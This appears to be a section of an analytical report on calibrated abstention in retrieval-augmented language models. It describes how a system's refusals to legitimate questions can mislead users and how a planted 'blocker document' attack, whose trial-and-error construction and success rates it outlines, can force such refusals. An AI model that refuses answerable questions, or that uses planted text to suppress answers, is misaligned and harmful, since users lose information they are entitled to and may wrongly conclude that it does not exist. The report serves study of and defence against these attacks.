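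### What caution gives up

One of NOVA's own examples shows a drawback of falling back on parametric knowledge. The question is which planet Maggie Simpson's alien father comes from in a Halloween episode of *The Simpsons*. One passage correctly names Rigel VII, and two false ones name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the contradiction, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence.

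The low confidence is an improvement, since a system with a confidence threshold would withhold that answer. But the model answered with a name that appears in none of the passages, even though the correct planet was in the prompt. Errors like this could greatly reduce accuracy on questions that need retrieval, such as those in ClashEval, where a correct passage doubled GPT-4o's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the contradicting passage may be true and the model's memory out of date. They accept this because they aim to calibrate the model's confidence, not to choose the right source. The rule treats real updates and planted falsehoods alike, and an attacker can write a falsehood as an update, as Lu and colleagues did.

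Abstaining also has a drawback, whose size can be calculated from the published CalibraRL scores. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know", no training | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Reward only for right answers | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
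| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

CalibraRL's share of right answers was one point lower than the untrained model's, and it gave two thirds fewer wrong answers. Compared with the model that almost always answers, its share of right answers was 23 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 38 points lower.

Which of these is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer score 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*h*. Answering almost every question scores highest when *h* is below about 0.5, TruthRL when it is between 0.5 and 1, and CalibraRL when it is above 1. Once *h* exceeds 2.2, CalibraRL's total is negative, so refusing every question would score higher. An operator who needs that much caution would need a stronger model or would have to withhold more of its answers.

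### Planted documents that cause refusals

An attacker can also exploit a system's caution by planting text that makes it refuse to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) call such text a blocker document in *Machine Against the RAG*. The system then replies that it lacks the information, or that answering would be unsafe or misleading. A business might use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, or an employee might use one to hide customer complaints.

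The researchers' main method adjusts a "blocker" document by trial and error until the system stops answering. The attacker doesn't need to know which model or retriever the system uses but has to send it thousands of queries. In each test, the researchers planted one blocker and the system retrieved five documents. The system retrieved the blocker for more than 97% of the targeted questions and never for others. Across six open models and two question sets, the blockers stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered. When the system retrieved ten documents instead of five, the rate fell from 66% to 51% for Llama 2 7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna 7B.

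These documents are easy to spot because they consist of odd strings of words, with an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine passages. Rewording the question also cut their success rate to between 2% and 16%. Blockers that GPT-4 wrote in ordinary prose aren't easy to spot this way, but they blocked only 1% to 53% of questions.

Documents built against one small model rarely worked on larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they blocked answers to at most 13% of questions. That may no longer be the limit. *TabooRAG Transferable Blocking* (2026), an entry in the security vendor Promptfoo's database, describes a newer attack whose documents also work on other models, and lists GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 among those affected.

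Shafran and colleagues also found that models with better scores on safety benchmarks were easier to block. Llama 2 7B ranked as the most trustworthy of three models on one benchmark and was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but it is plausible that an attacker can more easily block a model that already refuses readily.

Training like NOVA's might make blocking easier still, though nobody seems to have tested this. A planted passage would only have to contradict the genuine ones clearly enough for the model to disregard all of the passages, even if it didn't persuade the model. If the model didn't know the answer itself, its confidence would drop and the system would decline a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

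### False answers and refusals in two settings

Users who receive a refusal at least know to ask elsewhere, unlike those who receive a false answer, but a refusal can also mislead. If a lawyer searches a company's files for complaints and the system replies that they contain no relevant information, the lawyer may conclude that nobody complained. Shafran and colleagues argue that refusals are harder to catch than false answers because refusals are common and give a fact-checker nothing to check.

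A simple rule puts both harms on one scale. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *h* and a refusal costs *r*, the system should answer when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{h-r}{1+h}.$$

A question about the maximum dose of a drug has a high *h*, because a patient who takes too much may be injured, while a refusal may only mean the patient has to call a pharmacist. With *h* = 19 and *r* = 0, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. If someone has already taken an overdose and asks whether to go to hospital, a refusal is more harmful because delay is dangerous. Raising *r* to 9 lowers the threshold to 50%. A reply that declines to give medical details but tells the person to call emergency services would avoid most of both harms.

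Customer support usually involves smaller losses. A wrong answer about a shop's returns policy may lead to a wasted trip for the customer and a refund from the company, while every refusal takes up an employee's time. With *h* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 50%. But a customer who asks for an airline's phone number and gets a fake call centre's number could lose far more. Refusing also does less harm in that case, because the airline can supply the number from its own records. The threshold should therefore depend on the question as well as the industry.

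In both settings, the rule works only if *p* is accurate, but a planted passage can make *p* far too high. A false dose with a confidence of 0.97 would pass even the 95% threshold.
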